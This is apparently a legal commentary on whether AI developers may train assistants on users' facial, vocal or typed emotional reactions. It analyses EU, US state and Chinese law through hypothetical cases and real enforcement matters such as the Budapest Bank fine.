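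Deleting a user's name isn't enough to make the data anonymous. The data remain personal as long as the developer or someone else could identify the user by means they are reasonably likely to use, and an account number or the text of the conversation may make that easy. The average reaction of thousands of users to one answer would probably be anonymous, but the developer has to process individual reactions to calculate it, and the GDPR applies to that processing.

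The trained assistant may contain personal data too. The EDPB considers a model anonymous only if the likelihood of getting individuals' training data from it is insignificant. In emotion-based training, the text of the answers is probably a greater risk than users' facial reactions. The model receives only one number for each reaction, but training makes whole answers more likely, and an answer about a tax return may repeat the user's salary.

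### When do emotional data become sensitive?

The GDPR forbids processing special category data unless an exception applies. The categories are racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade union membership, genetic data, biometric data used to identify someone, health, and sex life or sexual orientation. Emotions are not on the list, so data about them are normally ordinary personal data. They can still become special category data if the developer uses them to identify someone, or if they reveal something about a person's health.

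The biometric route is narrower than the AI Act's definition of biometric data might suggest:

| | EU AI Act | GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| Where the data come from | Technical processing of physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics | The same |
| Must the data allow or confirm a person's unique identification? | No, in the Commission's view | Yes |
| When the stricter rules apply | When a system's purpose is to infer emotions or intentions from the data | When the purpose is to identify a person uniquely |

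The same video can therefore make the recogniser in Case A high-risk under the AI Act but remain ordinary personal data under the GDPR. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the Commission accepts this difference and keeps the GDPR's definition for data protection purposes.

To compare each person's reactions with that person's own average, a developer has to know whose reactions are whose. If everyone has their own account, the developer already knows. But if a family shares a tablet and the assistant tells them apart by voice, the developer is using biometric data to identify people, possibly without meaning to, and needs one of the exceptions.

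Whether emotion scores count as health data depends on what they reveal. The GDPR's definition includes mental health and requires neither a disclosed illness nor a diagnosis. One frown reveals nothing about a person's health, but a label such as "depressed" could, and so could months of scores showing that someone's voice has become steadily flatter. It would be risky for a developer to argue that each score is too unreliable to reveal anything and is useful only in large numbers. This is a reasonable description of how the training works, but even a mistaken inference about depression can harm someone if it is stored next to their name.

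In Case A, what the man says may be more sensitive than his face. A tax return can include medical expenses, union dues or, in some countries, church tax. The EDPB quotes a 2023 ruling of the EU Court of Justice in a dispute between Meta and the German competition authority (case C-252/21). Under that ruling, when a company collects data as a set and can't separate the items at the time, even one sensitive item brings the whole set under the prohibition unless an exception applies.

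The most realistic exception is explicit consent. Another covers information that people have manifestly made public. Under the same ruling, however, it is important to check whether they intended, by a clear affirmative action, to make the information accessible to the general public, and talking to an assistant at home is not such an action.

This treatment of emotions could change. *Governing Mental-State Inference* describes a non-binding 2025 UNESCO recommendation that asks governments to consider treating data that enable inferences about mental states as sensitive, whether or not they come from the brain. If the EU followed the recommendation, the developer would need an exception to use any data that enable inferences about users' emotions, including their facial expressions. The paper also warns against treating uncertain outputs as facts about someone's mind.

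### Consent or legitimate interests?

The GDPR offers several legal bases for processing personal data, and the EDPB confirms that none ranks above the others. A contract with the user is an unlikely basis for this kind of training, because the assistant can do what the user asks, such as explain a tax form, without scoring their facial expressions. That leaves consent and legitimate interests. Under legitimate interests, a company can process data without asking for consent if it passes a three-part test.

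The company must first have an interest that is lawful, clearly defined and real rather than speculative. The EDPB lists developing a conversational agent to assist users as a possible example, so the developer in Case A should meet this requirement. The developer in Case B probably fails it, because an interest that is contrary to law can't be legitimate. The EDPB includes the AI Act's bans among the laws to consider, although its examples are about manipulation.

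The processing must also be necessary, which means that no less intrusive method would achieve the purpose. This is difficult to show in Case A because the developer could ask for a rating, provide a thumbs-down button or hire raters. The EDPB compares the processing with alternatives that would work "just as effectively". It also quotes an opinion by an adviser to the Court under which an alternative only has to work adequately.

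The developer's best argument for using camera data is that few people press feedback buttons. But Meta's work with heart emojis suggests that a rare signal can be enough for a company with many users. Nobody has shown that a commercial assistant learns better from its customers' faces than from their deliberate feedback, so a regulator has good reason to doubt that the camera data is necessary.

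Finally, the interests and rights of the people concerned must not outweigh the company's interest. The EDPB considers how private the data are, how much the company collects and what may happen to people as a result. Benefits to users count in the company's favour. In Case A, one misread frown does little harm, and the man may get a better assistant next year. But the camera films him at home, and he can't easily control what his face shows.

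Much depends on what the user could reasonably expect. The EDPB doesn't consider a paragraph in a privacy policy enough to show that someone expects their data to be used for training. It also suggests asking whether the processing changes the service only for that user or for everyone. A user who turns on his camera may expect the assistant to slow down when he looks confused, but he is much less likely to expect his confusion to affect how it answers other people.

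In the Meta case, the Court accepted that product improvement could in principle be a legitimate interest. But it doubted that this interest could outweigh users' rights, particularly children's, given the scale of Meta's processing and its effect on users, who couldn't reasonably expect it. The case concerned data about people's online activity, not their faces. A developer could distinguish its own practice from Meta's by collecting much less data and explaining the practice clearly.

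Safeguards can also affect the balance. The EDPB's examples include replacing names with codes, publishing the balancing test, and letting people opt out without giving a reason before processing begins. Measures that the GDPR already requires don't count as extra safeguards.

Even with these measures, legitimate interests is a weak basis for Case A, mainly because it is hard to show that the training is necessary and that users would reasonably expect it. Consent is safer. It must be informed, specific and freely given, and withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it. The developer should provide a separate switch for training on users' reactions, leave it off by default, and still let people who refuse use the assistant on camera. A single button for accepting both the video feature and the training wouldn't give users a real choice.

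Requiring consent reduces the data available to the developer, because fewer people will turn a setting on than would leave it on by default. The people who consent may also differ from other users, for example by being more comfortable on camera, and the assistant will learn more from their reactions. The developer can check for such differences by comparing their ratings with those of people who refused.

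### The Budapest Bank case

In a 2022 Hungarian case, a regulator applied these rules to emotion recognition. Budapest Bank recorded its customer service calls. Every night, software searched the new recordings for keywords and estimated each caller's emotional state. The bank stored the results with the recordings for 45 days.

The software ranked callers by how likely they were to be dissatisfied or angry, and employees used the ranking to choose whom to call back. The Hungarian authority describes this in its own summary, which the EDPB published as *Data protection issues arising in connection with the use of Artificial Intelligence* (2022). The law firm CMS reports in *Hungary data authority issues heavy fine* that the bank also used the results to rate the work of its call-handling staff.

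The authority learned of the practice during another procedure and opened its own investigation in September 2021. The investigation covered more than three years, from May 2018, according to Lewis Silkin's *Budapest Bank stung with fine for carrying out emotional AI analysis incorrectly* (2022).

The bank relied on its legitimate interests in keeping customers and working efficiently. William Fry's *Hungarian data protection authority issues largest fine to date to a bank*, another law firm's account, notes that the authority found the bank's balancing of interests inadequate. Callers were not told about the voice analysis. They also had no technical means of objecting to it, and the bank knew this when it planned the system. The bank's own impact assessment found a high risk to customers' rights, but the bank did nothing effective to reduce it.

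The authority required a separate balancing of interests for staff because they are in a subordinate position. It did not classify the voice data as biometric special category data, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. The bank therefore lost under the rules for ordinary personal data.

In its decision of 8 February 2022, the authority found that the bank had breached the rules on lawfulness, purpose limitation, transparency, the right to object and data protection by design. It ordered the bank to stop analysing customers' emotions, and to make its processing comply with the GDPR if it wanted to continue. It also fined the bank 250 million forints (about €650,000), which CMS lists as the highest GDPR fine in Hungary to date.

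The breaches arose from capturing, inferring and storing emotional data, all of which a developer has to do before training begins, although the summary doesn't describe any training of a model on callers' emotions. The developer in Case A would also find it harder than the bank to argue that the analysis was necessary, because the bank used the results to help some of the callers it had analysed, while the man whose frown is used to train a future assistant may never use that assistant.

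The decision doesn't establish that emotion recognition always breaks the GDPR, because the bank failed to take steps that a careful developer would take, such as informing people and letting them refuse. But the authority also considered AI difficult to use transparently and safely, and expected additional safeguards, so fixing the privacy notice alone would probably not have been enough.

### Can a developer reuse existing recordings?

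The GDPR's principle of purpose limitation limits when a company can train AI on video calls it recorded for another purpose, such as handling complaints or checking the quality of its service. The new purpose must be compatible with the original one unless the company obtains consent or a specific law allows the reuse. Compatibility depends on the link between the two purposes, the context in which the data was collected, the nature of the data, the consequences for the people recorded and any safeguards.

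Emotion-based training does badly on most of these points. A customer who disputes a bill on a video call expects the company to keep the recording in case the dispute continues, but has no reason to expect it to score their irritation and train an assistant on the scores. Likewise, a user who agreed only to let the assistant adapt to their mood during a conversation has no reason to expect training that would change the service for other people, so the developer should ask for consent again.

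The developer could instead ask the people in the old recordings for consent and delete the recordings of those who don't reply. This may leave few recordings, but they will have a clear legal basis. Stating the training purpose before recording anyone would be simpler. "Improving our services" would probably be too vague, because the EDPB expects details such as the type of model and what it will do.

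### Children, bystanders and objections

A developer must carry out a data protection impact assessment before any processing that is likely to create a high risk for people. Scoring the faces of many users in their homes would almost certainly qualify. The Budapest Bank case shows that the assessment has to lead to changes. For Case A, these might include deleting the video as soon as the recogniser has produced a score, and keeping the scores separate from account names.

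When an online service relies on consent, the GDPR requires a parent's authorisation for children under 16, though member states can lower the age to 13. The Court's doubts about product improvement were also strongest for children. If a developer can't reliably tell who is under age, it would be better to exclude accounts that children are likely to use than to estimate ages from users' faces, because that would add another analysis of the same data.

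Bystanders are harder to deal with. The man in Case A may consent, but his consent doesn't cover his daughter when she leans into view or a friend talking in the background. The developer could stop scoring whenever the camera detects a second face or the microphone a second voice. Detection would still briefly process the bystander's data, but legitimate interests is a much better basis for this, because the purpose is to avoid collecting more. Stopping would also improve the training data, since the man may be smiling at his daughter rather than at the answer.

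If the developer relies on legitimate interests, users have a right to object for reasons relating to their particular situation. Someone with facial paralysis, for example, could object that the recogniser misclassifies their expressions. The developer must then stop using the person's data unless it has compelling grounds that override that person's interests. If the developer relies on consent, users can withdraw it.

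Both rights are much more useful before training than after. ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI*, a legal commentary, argues that the right to object becomes largely theoretical once a model has learned from the data, because there is no obvious way to remove one person's contribution. The EDPB suggests leaving a reasonable period between collection and training. If the developer in Case A waited a month before training on each score and showed users what it had collected, users could delete their reactions before they affected the model.

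### Staff, raters and typed messages

In Case B, the handlers' consent would rarely be valid even if the AI Act didn't ban the system, because employees may fear the consequences of refusing. The GDPR matters more if the employer turns the cameras off and the developer trains on frustration in the handlers' typed messages, because the Commission doesn't apply the AI Act's ban to text but the GDPR still covers it. The developer would need to balance the interests again with the handlers' subordinate position in mind, as the Hungarian authority required. Its case would be stronger if the insurer could never see the scores and each handler could opt out without the insurer knowing.

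The paid raters in Case C know why the camera is there, so the training is within their expectations. They are also few enough that the developer can explain the process to each one. Legitimate interests is therefore a more plausible basis than in Case A, particularly if the developer is testing whether faces provide a useful signal at all, since a button can't replace the camera in that test. But choosing which raters to rehire based on how expressive they are would be a different purpose and would need its own justification. Complying with the GDPR also wouldn't make the project lawful if the AI Act's workplace ban applied.

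Case D probably falls outside the AI Act's definition of emotion recognition, but the GDPR applies to it in full. The woman's complaint and the label "frustrated" are both personal data. Legitimate interests is a better legal basis here than in Case A. She chose to tell the assistant that it had given her three wrong answers, and she might reasonably expect the company to learn from that. Reading her message is also less intrusive than filming her face.

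The difficulty in Case D is the rest of the conversation, because people type about their illnesses, beliefs and relationships. A large collection of chats will almost certainly contain special category data. The developer could filter out such conversations before training and keep only the complaint and the answer it refers to. But no filter will catch everything, and under the Meta ruling even one sensitive item can matter.

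### The proposed changes

The EU is considering changes that would make training easier. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. Under the proposal, companies could rely on legitimate interests to train and operate AI systems, subject to conditions, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*.

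The provision has been contested in the Council, which represents the member states' governments. *Parliament adopts the AI Omnibus*, an update from the compliance company iubenda, reports that a compromise text in June 2026 deleted it after ambassadors failed to agree. It returned in the position that the Council announced on 21 October in a press release, *Digital rulebook* (2026). The Council rejected the Commission's plan to narrow the definition of personal data, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

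None of this is law yet. The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, according to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), a German news report. Parliament will then negotiate with the Council and the Commission. Its members have already proposed more than 1,000 amendments, according to the campaign site GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*.

Commentators disagree about how much the Council's text would change. According to KIberblick, the text confirms that developers can use legitimate interests, keeps the balancing test, and guarantees a right to object whatever the legal basis. The privacy group noyb argues that the text would automatically assume that a company's interest outweighs people's rights. Max Schrems, noyb's founder, calls this a "digital expropriation of Europeans" in the group's *AI* (2026). KIberblick's interpretation seems more likely to be right,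 because the proposed article refers to the existing provision on legitimate interests, which includes the balancing test. If so, the developer in Case A would still have to explain why it needs a camera.

Workers could lose a way of finding out how companies use their data. The Council wants to make it easier for companies to refuse data access requests they consider unfounded or excessive. A rater in Case C might need such a request to discover that they had lost further work because of a low expressiveness score. *Digitaler Omnibus* (Turki, 2026) reports that a European Trade Union Institute study predicts the Commission's proposal will weaken employees' data rights.

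The Council's text would also relax the rules on sensitive data, but only where such data end up in a training set incidentally. Companies would have to delete any they found or, if that was technically impossible, keep them out of the model's outputs and away from third parties. This exception could cover the church tax on the man's return, but not a mood score that amounts to health data, because the developer would have collected the score on purpose.

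## How do American laws limit training on emotions?

The United States has no general federal law on emotion recognition, so the limits on training come mainly from the states. California restricts employers who infer workers' emotions, while Illinois and Texas regulate scans of faces and voices. Other laws apply to nerve signals or companion chatbots. A developer who wants to use a frown as a training signal may need a signed release in Illinois but no permission in Texas. In California, the developer may be unable to use an employee's frown at all.

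Federal law still sets some limits. The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive practices, and has ordered some companies to delete models built on improperly obtained data. A company that promised not to analyse users' faces and then trained on their expressions would be an obvious target for the agency. Online services also need a parent's consent before they knowingly collect personal information from a child under 13. Neither rule settles whether a developer can train on the reactions of an adult who knows about the camera.

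### California's ban at work

California's AB 1883 is the closest American counterpart to the EU's workplace ban. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026 with several other worker-protection laws (Governor of California, *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger*, 2026). The enacted text forbids employers to use AI-based workplace surveillance tools on employees to recognise, infer or predict "an individual's emotional state", or to collect neural data (reproduced in GovBuddy, *AB 1883*, 2026).

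A "surveillance tool" is any system that collects employees' data, communications, actions, biometrics or behaviour by means other than direct observation by a person, even if the employer isn't using it to monitor anyone. An assistant that stores what employees type to it appears to qualify, because it collects their communications. If AI then labels a message as frustrated, the employer appears to break the ban.

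This would make AB 1883 broader than the EU ban, which in the European Commission's view doesn't cover typed text. The broader reading seems more likely to prevail, because the enacted definition explicitly includes communications. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1883 (Bryan)* (2026), an official analysis of an earlier draft, also discusses software that alerts employers to a "toxic" tone in staff communications. But an employer could argue that California lawmakers were thinking of faces and voices, because in the same analysis the bill's union sponsor describes emotion recognition as using biometric data such as facial expression, heart rate and tone of voice. The law is too new for courts to have tested it.

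AB 1883 does not define "emotional state", so a developer could argue that preferring one answer to another is an opinion, not an emotional state. This argument is plausible for a system that only predicts which of two answers an employee would choose, but much less so for one that scores displeasure.

The sponsor's main example is software that listened to call-centre workers at the insurers MetLife and Humana, prompted them to sound happier, and told supervisors which workers needed the most prompts. Nobody at the insurer in Case B receives such a report, but Case B would probably break the law too, because nothing in AB 1883 limits it to cases where a manager sees the result or the worker suffers from it.

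The insurer's best defence is that it uses the assistant to handle claims, and that only the developer uses it to read emotions. This might work if the developer had concealed the practice, but would be much weaker if the insurer had signed a licence that allowed the developer to score its staff. The developer would probably not be liable under AB 1883, because the ban applies to employers and the developer does not employ the claims handlers, though in the EU both companies would be in breach.

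AB 1883 has no exclusion for research or product development. Its main exemption covers aviation, space, defence and national security work, but only if the tool is reasonably necessary to comply with a federal law or contract. An AI company therefore couldn't use a defence contract to justify training an ordinary consumer assistant on its employees' reactions.

The safety exception is less clear. The April draft allowed surveillance tools for safety only if they did not use AI to infer emotions. The final text permits a tool "to ensure safety, or otherwise if it does not meet the specifications" of the ban. This could mean that employers may infer emotions for safety reasons, or that the final condition also applies to safety tools, so the ban still covers them. The removal of the explicit April wording favours the first interpretation. Under either interpretation, making an assistant more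 helpful is not a safety purpose.

The text of AB 1883 gives no start date. The legal survey *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments* says that California laws generally take effect on 1 January of the following year unless they specify otherwise. The likely date for AB 1883 is therefore 1 January 2027.

### What a violation could cost in California

The state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce AB 1883. They can seek court orders, punitive damages and legal fees, as well as a penalty of up to $500 for each violation. The law does not define what counts as one violation, which makes the cost hard to predict. Suppose the insurer in Case B has 200 claims handlers in California, and the recogniser scores 30 reactions from each of them per day. The maximum penalty is $100,000 if each handler counts as one violation, but $3 million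 a day if each score does.

Earlier versions of the bill would also have let employees sue directly, as the digests in CalMatters' *AB 1883* (2026) show. The California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker* reports that a Senate committee removed this right. But the final text still mentions employees among those who may recover a penalty. Employees may also be able to sue indirectly under California's Private Attorneys General Act, which lets them seek many labour-law penalties on the state's behalf.

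### California's rule on risk assessments

California's privacy regulations come closer than AB 1883 to regulating training itself. They implement the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA), which applies to larger businesses and protects employees as well as customers. Section 7150 requires a risk assessment for certain activities. One is processing personal information that a business intends to use to train emotion-recognition technology, according to *New CCPA Risk Assessment and Automated Decision Making Technology Regulations*, a guide by the law firm Wyrick.

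The business must assess the risks before it starts, regularly submit information about its assessments to the state's privacy agency, and hand over the full reports on demand, according to a Future of Privacy Forum issue brief (2025). The regulations took effect on 1 January 2026, and businesses have until the end of 2027 to assess activities that were already under way. The assessment requirement doesn't include getting consumers' consent to the practice.

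The wording clearly covers a company that trains a recogniser on Californians' faces. Training an assistant on the recogniser's scores is a separate activity, and an assistant that can't read emotions is not obviously emotion-recognition technology just because it was trained on such scores. The developer in Case A could therefore argue that it needs no assessment if it bought a finished recogniser and used the recordings only to improve the assistant. This argument would fail if the developer also used the recordings to make the recogniser more accurate, which it would have good reason to do.

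Typed messages probably fall outside this part of Section 7150, which lists emotion recognition alongside facial recognition and other technology that identifies or profiles people physically or biologically. In an early draft, the CPPA (2024), the state's privacy agency, gave vocal intonation, facial expression and gesture as examples of signals such profiling might use to infer emotion. The CPPA later modified the definition, but the draft shows that the agency was concerned with physical signals rather than text. In Case D, Californians would still have their general rights under the CCPA, such as the right to ask what personal information a company holds about them and to request its deletion.

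The Assembly committee's analysis also cites a separate California law that requires consent from everyone in a confidential conversation before it is recorded. In Case A, that could include a friend talking to the man in the same room, so stopping the recording when another voice appears would help under this law, as it does under European law.

### Face and voice scans in Illinois

The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 applies to private companies that collect fingerprints, voiceprints, or scans of the retina, iris, hand, or face geometry. Before collecting any of these, a company must tell the person in writing what it is collecting, why, and for how long, and get a written release, which can be electronic. The company must also publish a retention policy and destroy the data once it has achieved the original purpose, or within three years of the person's last interaction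 with the company, whichever comes first.

People can sue under the Act without showing any harm beyond the violation, as the Illinois Supreme Court held in *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* (2019). They can recover $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one, or their actual losses if those are higher. In 2023, the same court held in *Cothron v. White Castle* that a separate claim arises each time a company scans someone. Under that ruling, a user with 200 scored reactions could have claimed $200,000 for negligence, although judges could award less. Lawmakers amended the Act in 2024 so that a person can recover only once when a company repeatedly collects the same biometric by the same method.

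Even with that amendment, a company that collects scans from 10,000 users in Illinois without a release could owe $10 million if it was negligent and $50 million if it was reckless. This liability gives developers a much stronger reason to ask permission than a penalty that only a busy state agency can pursue.

The main dispute over emotion-based training is whether the Act covers a face scan that identifies nobody. In *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024), a man without a Facebook account sued over Facebook's analysis of photographs his friends had uploaded. Facebook's software converted each face into a string of numbers, called a face signature, and compared it with the faces of known users. The federal appeals court for the western states reasoned that a biometric identifier must be able to identify a person, and it ruled for Meta because the evidence showed that non-users' face signatures could not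 identify them.

A federal trial court in Illinois had taken a broader view a few months earlier, in *Deyerler v. HireVue*. Job applicants alleged that HireVue, a video-interview company, had scanned the geometry of their faces to assess them. HireVue argued that they had not shown it used the scans to identify them. The court let the main claims proceed, reasoning that the Act counts scans of face geometry as biometric identifiers whether or not a company uses them to identify anyone.

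The text supports both interpretations. The word "identifier" favours Meta's. But the Act separately defines "biometric information" as information based on an identifier and "used to identify an individual". The definition of an identifier doesn't include this condition, which suggests that lawmakers left it out on purpose. A higher court decided *Zellmer* based on evidence, whereas the *HireVue* court only had to decide whether the applicants' allegations could support a claim. However, neither ruling binds the Illinois state courts, which have final authority over what an Illinois statute means.

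In Case A, the developer would rely on *Zellmer* and argue that its recogniser measures the man's frown but cannot identify him from it. *Zellmer* isn't a perfect comparison, because the man has an account and the developer stores his score next to it. He could argue that the developer therefore knows exactly whose face it has scanned, and the developer would answer that it knows this from the login, not from his face. With so much money at stake, it would be sensible for the developer to get a written release from Illinois users rather than rely on winning that argument.

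Voice raises the same issue. A recording alone is not a voiceprint, and measuring loudness or speed might not create one. But a developer whose assistant tells family members apart by voice could not rely on *Zellmer*. The Act does not cover typed text, so it doesn't affect Case D.

Case B shows how differently Illinois and Europe treat consent. The Illinois Act explicitly allows an employer to require employees to sign a release as a condition of employment, while European regulators doubt that employees can freely consent. The insurer may not need the release, because the Act exempts financial institutions subject to a federal financial privacy law, a group that generally includes insurers. The developer is not an insurer and would still need a release if it collected the handlers' face scans.

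### Texas and its exemption for AI training

Texas also regulates face geometry and voiceprints, but a company only has to inform people and obtain their consent, which doesn't have to be in writing. Individuals can't sue, but the state's attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation. In 2024, Meta agreed to pay Texas $1.4 billion to settle claims over its facial recognition.

Under a 2025 amendment, in force since 1 January 2026, the biometric law no longer applies to developing, training or evaluating AI systems, unless someone uses or deploys the system to identify a specific individual. Under this law, the developer in Case A could therefore scan the man's face for a training reward without his consent, as long as the system didn't identify him. If the developer later used the same scan for another commercial purpose, such as recognising customers in a shop, the law's penalties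 and its rules on keeping and destroying biometric data would apply.

Illinois and Texas law list nearly the same biometric identifiers, but Texas relaxes its rules for AI training and Illinois has no comparable exemption. A company that operates nationally will probably find it easier to ask every user for a release than to maintain separate datasets for each state.

### The xAI recordings and paid raters

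In July 2025, Business Insider reported that xAI, which develops the Grok chatbot, had asked more than 200 employees to record their facial expressions. The project, called Skippy, involved filming conversations between colleagues, partly to help Grok interpret human expressions. The consent form gave xAI perpetual rights to use the recordings, and some employees refused to take part. In November, The Wall Street Journal reported that xAI had described providing such data as a job requirement.

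The project resembles Case C because in both, a developer paid people to provide expressions for training. But xAI reportedly wanted recordings to teach a model about faces, whereas the developer in Case C scores raters' reactions to learn which answers they like. This difference could matter under AB 1883, which was not yet law when xAI made its recordings.

Filming an employee does not in itself involve inferring an emotion. After AB 1883 takes effect, a company in California could probably still ask an employee to look surprised and store the video with the label "surprised", because it would be recording its own instruction, as the researchers in the virtual-reality headset experiment did. But if the company ran software over the videos to work out how the employees felt, it would be using AI to infer their emotional states. Case C depends on this kind of inference, so it would probably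 be unlawful if the raters were employees.

Many raters are officially independent contractors. The April draft of AB 1883 explicitly protected contractors, and business groups asked lawmakers to remove that protection. The final version protects only employees, but it defines "employ" broadly, as engaging, suffering or permitting someone to work. California's labour code also presumes that paid workers are employees unless the company can show, among other things, that their work is outside its usual business. An AI developer would struggle to show this about people who rate its models, so it can't safely avoid the ban by calling them contractors.

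The answer is different in Illinois, where the developer could require its employees to sign a release. A perpetual licence would still conflict with the duty to destroy face scans once their purpose is achieved or within three years of the last interaction. The developer might be able to keep ordinary video for longer, because the Act regulates scans of face geometry and excludes photographs. In Texas, the training exemption would probably cover both the xAI project and Case C.

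California's risk-assessment rule fits the xAI project better than AB 1883 does. A company that started a similar project today would have to assess the risks first, because it would be processing Californians' personal information to train emotion-recognition technology.

Another new California law, SB 947, could help raters whose faces are hard to read. It prohibits employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*). If the employer relies mainly on such a system, a person has to corroborate the result. A developer therefore couldn't dismiss an employed rater solely because software classified her expressions as uninformative. But the law is less useful to a rater hired for a single session, because not inviting her back may not count as a dismissal.

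### Nerve signals and companion chatbots

Since 2025, California has treated neural data as sensitive personal information, which gives consumers a right to limit how companies use it. Neural data means information from measuring the central or peripheral nervous system, but not information inferred from other sources. The brain signals in the robot-arm experiment clearly qualify, while a frown doesn't, even though nerves control the muscles that produce it. Electrical recordings from facial muscles, like those in the headset experiment, are harder to classify because they measure muscle activity that nerves trigger.

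AB 1883 uses essentially the same definition for its separate ban on collecting neural data. A California employer whose AI-based equipment collected employees' brain signals would therefore break the ban whatever the signals revealed, and couldn't avoid the law by arguing that noticing an error is not an emotion.

Colorado added neural data to its privacy law in 2024, as part of a wider category called biological data. Companies need consent to process this data, but the category includes only data that a company uses or intends to use for identification. The rule might therefore not cover a developer who used brain signals only to reward a model's good answers. Meta relied on the same limitation in Illinois, but Colorado lawmakers wrote it into the definition.

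Laws on companion chatbots, by contrast, require companies to notice some emotions. California's SB 243, signed in October 2025 (Governor of California, 2025), applies to chatbots that can meet users' social needs through a continuing relationship. Operators must have a protocol for responding to suicidal thoughts, including referral to a crisis service. New York requires AI companions to have a similar protocol for detecting expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm.

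Operators will often meet these duties by analysing what users type. The duties neither ban nor authorise training on the results. For example, a legal reason to refer a suicidal user to a crisis line doesn't justify using the user's message as a reward signal in training. Such training could also be dangerous. If a user seems calmer after the chatbot agrees with a hopeless remark, rewarding calm would encourage more such replies.

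Illinois goes further in therapy, where it has prohibited licensed therapists since August 2025 from letting AI detect their clients' emotions or mental states. The ban covers therapists' use of AI, not general assistants, so it would not affect the woman who complains about three wrong answers in Case D. Unless the assistant is a companion chatbot or she is using it at work, American law leaves the developer largely free to train on her frustration, subject to general privacy rights and the developer's own promises.

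### Could federal law override the states?

Congress can override state laws, a power called pre-emption. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and asked for proposals for a national law. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, so the state laws still apply unless Congress overrides them or a court blocks them.

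As of early December 2026, Congress does not appear to have limited the training of AI on users' emotions. California was still passing new AI laws in September. *New Year, New Employment Laws*, a guide from the employment law firm Littler, includes restrictions on workplace surveillance among the changes employers should prepare for in January 2027.

A future federal law might affect some of these statutes more than others. AB 1883 is more exposed than the Illinois Act because its ban applies only to tools that use AI. The Illinois Act, which is much older than the current dispute, regulates the collection of face scans and voiceprints whether or not AI is involved. If Congress overrode only state laws aimed at AI, California employees could lose their protection against emotion inference while Illinois consumers kept the right to sue over a face scan.

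## How do China and other countries regulate emotion reading by AI?

China's newest rules require companies that run AI companions to notice when a user is in serious distress or becoming dependent. They also restrict training on sensitive conversations. A provider may therefore have to analyse a message to protect the user who wrote it, but need that user's separate consent before training a model on it. Outside China, a UNESCO recommendation and Chile's constitution deal with information about the mind more generally.

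### Which services the Chinese rules cover

China's Interim Measures for the Management of AI Human-Like Interaction Services took effect on 15 July 2026. The Cyberspace Administration of China (2025), the country's internet regulator, published a draft on 27 December 2025 and issued the final text with four other government bodies on 10 April 2026. One reason for the rules is concern about children. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) cites a survey of more than 8,500 minors in which more than a fifth said they wanted to talk only with AI.

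The measures apply to services that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating to provide sustained emotional interaction, according to a full translation by the Japanese law firm City-Yuwa (2026). They cover text, images, audio and video. Customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and research are exempt unless they involve sustained emotional interaction.

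The word "sustained" was not in the draft. Singer and Sheehan (2026) point out in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them* that the draft definition could include nearly every public chatbot, since most of them will respond emotionally if a user prompts them to. They also describe a test proposed by Hong Yanqing, a legal scholar who helps write China's technical standards. Under this test, a dialogue is an emotional interaction if it meets two of three criteria: emotion recognition is switched on, its results affect the model's outputs, and the model has a structured empathetic style.

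Under Hong's test, even a safety feature could bring a general chatbot under the rules. A chatbot that recognises a suicidal message and responds with comfort seems to meet the first two criteria. The final text makes this less likely, because one such exchange is hardly sustained interaction.

The definition is still vague. Dong and Wang (2026) call the term "emotional interaction" highly abstract in *Precise Regulation in the Field of AI Anthropomorphic Interactive Services and Its Achievement*. They suggest asking whether the system has a continuing exchange with the same person, draws on that person's history, offers comfort beyond the task, and exists mainly to build a relationship.

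The measures apply only to services for the public in China. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) concludes that they probably do not cover foreign providers or services for internal use or research. The insurer's assistant in Case B would therefore probably be exempt. The measures also have no equivalent of the EU's ban on inferring emotions at work.

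### What a provider has to notice

The draft explicitly required providers to be able to recognise a user's state, and to assess the user's emotions and degree of dependence. The final text drops that wording, and Article 13 instead requires providers to promptly identify the safety risks users face, while protecting their privacy.

If a user shows extreme emotional swings, the service must respond with calming content and encourage the user to seek help. If a user is clearly at risk of suicide or self-harm, or faces a major financial loss, the provider must help and promptly contact a guardian or emergency contact. The draft would also have required a human to take over a conversation about suicide, but the final text omits this requirement. Singer and Sheehan report that another scholar, Jeremy Daum, objected that a stranger suddenly appearing in a conversation the user thought was private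 could make things worse.

Under a separate rule, a provider that discovers signs of dependence must use a pop-up or similar notice to remind the user that the replies come from AI. All users also get a reminder after every two hours of continuous use, which only requires the provider to track time.

A provider is unlikely to avoid these duties by never looking for distress, even though several of them begin only when it "discovers" something. Article 10 requires providers to be able to protect users' mental health and warn of excessive dependence. They must also carry out a safety assessment before launch and again when they reach a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users, and that assessment examines how they identify users in extreme states.

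But the measures don't prescribe a method. Without a camera, a provider can look for distress in what people type and for dependence in how long they use the service. So it would be hard to argue that the rules require a company to score users' faces, especially since a face is weak evidence of what someone feels.

### What the rules say about training

The draft prohibited providers from training models on users' interaction data or sensitive personal information without separate consent, meaning agreement to that particular use. This would have been a large change because, according to Singer and Sheehan, existing Chinese standards let companies collect such data by default if users can opt out, and almost all the companies train on it. Singer and Sheehan predicted that the regulator would soften or remove the provision.

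The final text softened the consent rule. Article 16 requires separate consent only for interaction data that are themselves sensitive personal information, unless another law provides otherwise. The law firm Han Kun (2026) describes the rule more broadly, as covering the data used to train human-like services, and warns companies that their opt-out systems may need to change. That warning is sound for sensitive conversations, but Article 16 is too narrow for it to apply to all conversations.

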